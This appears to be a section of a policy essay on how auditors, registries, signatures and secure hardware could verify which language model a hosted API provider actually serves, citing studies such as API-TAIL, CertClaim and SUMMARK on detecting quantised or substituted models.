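A provider can also change the model without intending to cheat anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that sends requests to a different variant when the usual one is overloaded. A provider may also switch to a lower-precision, quantised copy to save memory.

Such differences are common among companies that host open models. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, examined 36 endpoints that offered one of two open models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. They set ten apart for using 4-bit weights, adding their own instructions or ignoring the customer's chosen temperature. Eight of the ten used 4-bit weights.

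People disagree about whether a quantised copy is still the same model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept a developer's official 8-bit copy as the genuine model but treat a 4-bit copy as a substitute. Both copies would have different checksums from the original. Quantisation can have little effect on performance. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the knowledge test MMLU in its original form and 77.8% at 8-bit precision. A registry would have to state which copies its code covers, or honest providers wouldn't know when they needed a new code.

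### How an outsider can test the name

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family but seldom their size or precision, and that a provider could often make a model give a false name by adding one sentence to its instructions. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because even at temperature zero, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

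A better method is to compare many answers statistically. One version that Cai and colleagues tested works like this:

1. The auditor obtains a reference, either by running the model's weights or by using an endpoint they trust.
2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the reference and to the service, with the same settings, and collects many answers from each.
3. Software measures how much the two sets of answers differ.
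4. It then mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the difference again. It repeats this a thousand times to see how large a difference chance can produce.
5. If fewer than 5% of the random splits differ as much as the real sets did, the auditor concludes that the service isn't running the reference model in the same way.

The test often misses small changes. For smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time. When the provider of a larger model used the substitute for only a fifth of the answers, the test did no better than chance. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

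Mei and colleagues designed their October 2026 method to catch a provider that uses a different model for a small share of its answers. The auditor runs the claimed model's weights and calculates how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. An unusual sampling temperature makes the whole batch more or less surprising, so the software first finds the temperature that fits the batch best. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising, and the service fails if there are more of them than an honest service would produce.

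In simulated audits that each used 200 real responses, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider used another model for one answer in ten, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

The method was weakest at telling one version from the next. When one answer in ten came from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, instead of Qwen3.8-27B, the detection rate ranged from zero to 69%, depending on who served the old model and how long the answers were. An auditor is therefore much more likely to catch a reseller who swaps in a different company's model than a provider who keeps using the previous release without disclosing it.

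### When an honest setting looks like a substitute

All these tests measure whether the answers differ, but an honest provider's settings can also make them differ a great deal. Mei and colleagues found that the Qwen developer's own endpoint appeared to discourage the model from repeating itself. When their method did not count such settings as honest behaviour, it wrongly flagged the developer in 26.9% of audits on short answers. Counting them reduced the figure to 3.5%.

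Lu and colleagues studied the problem in coding agents, where the provider controls more of the settings. They ran six earlier tests on a service that really was using Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations a provider might reasonably choose. Every test wrongly flagged the service as using a different model in at least one configuration. Three flagged it in every audit when the provider had turned reasoning off.

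Collecting more evidence makes false accusations more likely. The answers really do differ, so a larger sample makes the auditor more confident that something has changed but doesn't show that the change is innocent. When Lu and colleagues compared services only with the default configuration, quadrupling the number of coding tasks raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%.

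Their November 2026 method, CertClaim, makes the permitted configurations part of the claim. The auditor records how the genuine model behaves in each one, then fails the service only if no single configuration explains all the evidence from it. So the provider can't use one configuration to explain the service's coding style and another to explain its answers to other questions.

The error rates below come from different experiments, so they don't show which test is best:

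| Test | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions caught |
|---|---:|---|
| Comparison of answers, as checked by Zhang and colleagues | 4.7% | 81% |
| Fingerprinting, as checked by Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 95% |
| API-TAIL, 200 requests | At most 6.9% | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases, with one answer in ten substituted |
| CertClaim, 18 experimental settings | 1% | 97% on average |

CertClaim was least reliable on models made by blending the claimed model with a close relative. Like the other methods, it also needs a trustworthy reference for comparison. An auditor can download the weights of an open model, but the only reference for a closed model is the developer's own endpoint. The test can therefore show that a reseller's GPT differs from OpenAI's, but it can't show that OpenAI is serving the version it registered.

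### What a registry would have to add

Whoever attaches a registry code to a response is claiming that the registered version produced it. To make that claim trustworthy, the registry would first need to record the serving configurations permitted for each version, much as Lu and colleagues do. An auditor could then tell a permitted change from the substitution of another model. Developers may resist publishing the hidden instructions in these configurations, but they could disclose them only to inspectors.

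Providers would also need to sign their claims about which version produced each response. The registry would publish a public key for each provider. With every response, the provider's software would attach the version's code, the time, and checksums of the request and the answer, all signed with the matching secret key. Anyone could use the public key to confirm that the statement came from that provider and that nobody had altered it. A researcher who saved these statements could publish them with a paper.

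A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true, so a provider could sign "version 3" while running version 2. But customers would then hold a signed statement that the provider couldn't easily disown, and the law could penalize false statements. The penalty should be small for a mistake that the provider corrects promptly and large for deliberate deception, or providers will have a reason to hide their mistakes.

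Inspectors would still have to check whether providers are serving the registered model. They could buy access under ordinary customer names and send ordinary-looking requests, so that a provider couldn't single them out for better treatment. For closed models, the registry would have to require developers to let inspectors use a reference copy of each registered version.

A failed test should lead to an inspection, not directly to a fine. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 services, and 20 of them are cheating. If the test catches 95% of cheating services and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, it would flag 19 cheating services and 49 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of the flagged services would be honest. Repeating the test would help only where the false alarm happened by chance. A service flagged because of an unusual but honest setting would probably fail again.

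Secure hardware could provide stronger evidence than a provider's promise, because some recent chips have a protected area that can certify which software and weights are running inside it. Cai and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model, and it reduced total output by less than 3% with the server handling 64 requests at once, though answers took about 16% longer to start. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and providers would have to install the system and publish enough about their software for outsiders to interpret the certificate.

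*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less resource-intensive method called SUMMARK. Before a provider launches its service, a trusted auditor trains a small addition to each model that makes it use certain secret words more often when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor can later check a published summary for those words. This verifies the summary but not necessarily the answer beside it. The tests distinguished only model families and sizes, so the method would need further work to identify versions.

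### Resellers and anonymous deployments

An obvious objection is that these measures work best on the companies that need them least, such as OpenAI and Google, which have addresses, lawyers and reputations. Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 unofficial services they studied belonged to individuals whose identity customers couldn't verify, and four of the 17 had closed by the time they finished the paper. A regulator would struggle to find and fine such operators. Some services outside the study have begun to display "model verification passed" badges, which anyone can copy.

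The objection applies to penalties, but less to signatures. A reseller that secretly used GLM-4-9B couldn't produce OpenAI's signature for the answer, so it would have to leave the signature out. A journal could then treat the result as unverified without knowing who ran the service. If a reseller passed requests to the real model but added its own instructions, the signed checksum wouldn't match the researcher's original request, which would reveal the change.

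Journals and conferences could apply a weaker version of this rule now. Zhang and colleagues want reviewers to question results from undisclosed or unverified services, as they would question data of unknown origin. A ban alone would be unfair to researchers who have no legal way to buy access, so they also suggest that colleagues in supported countries run the queries through the official service. Researchers who don't need a leading closed model can avoid resellers by running an open model on their own machines.

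For incidents, the objection is much harder to answer. A criminal who runs an open model on a private machine won't attach a signature, and victims can't insist on one. Investigators who recover the model's files can compare their checksum with the registry, but if the criminal has changed the model, for example by fine-tuning or quantising it, the checksum will match nothing there. They will then have to use the same statistical tests as everyone else to work out which model it came from.
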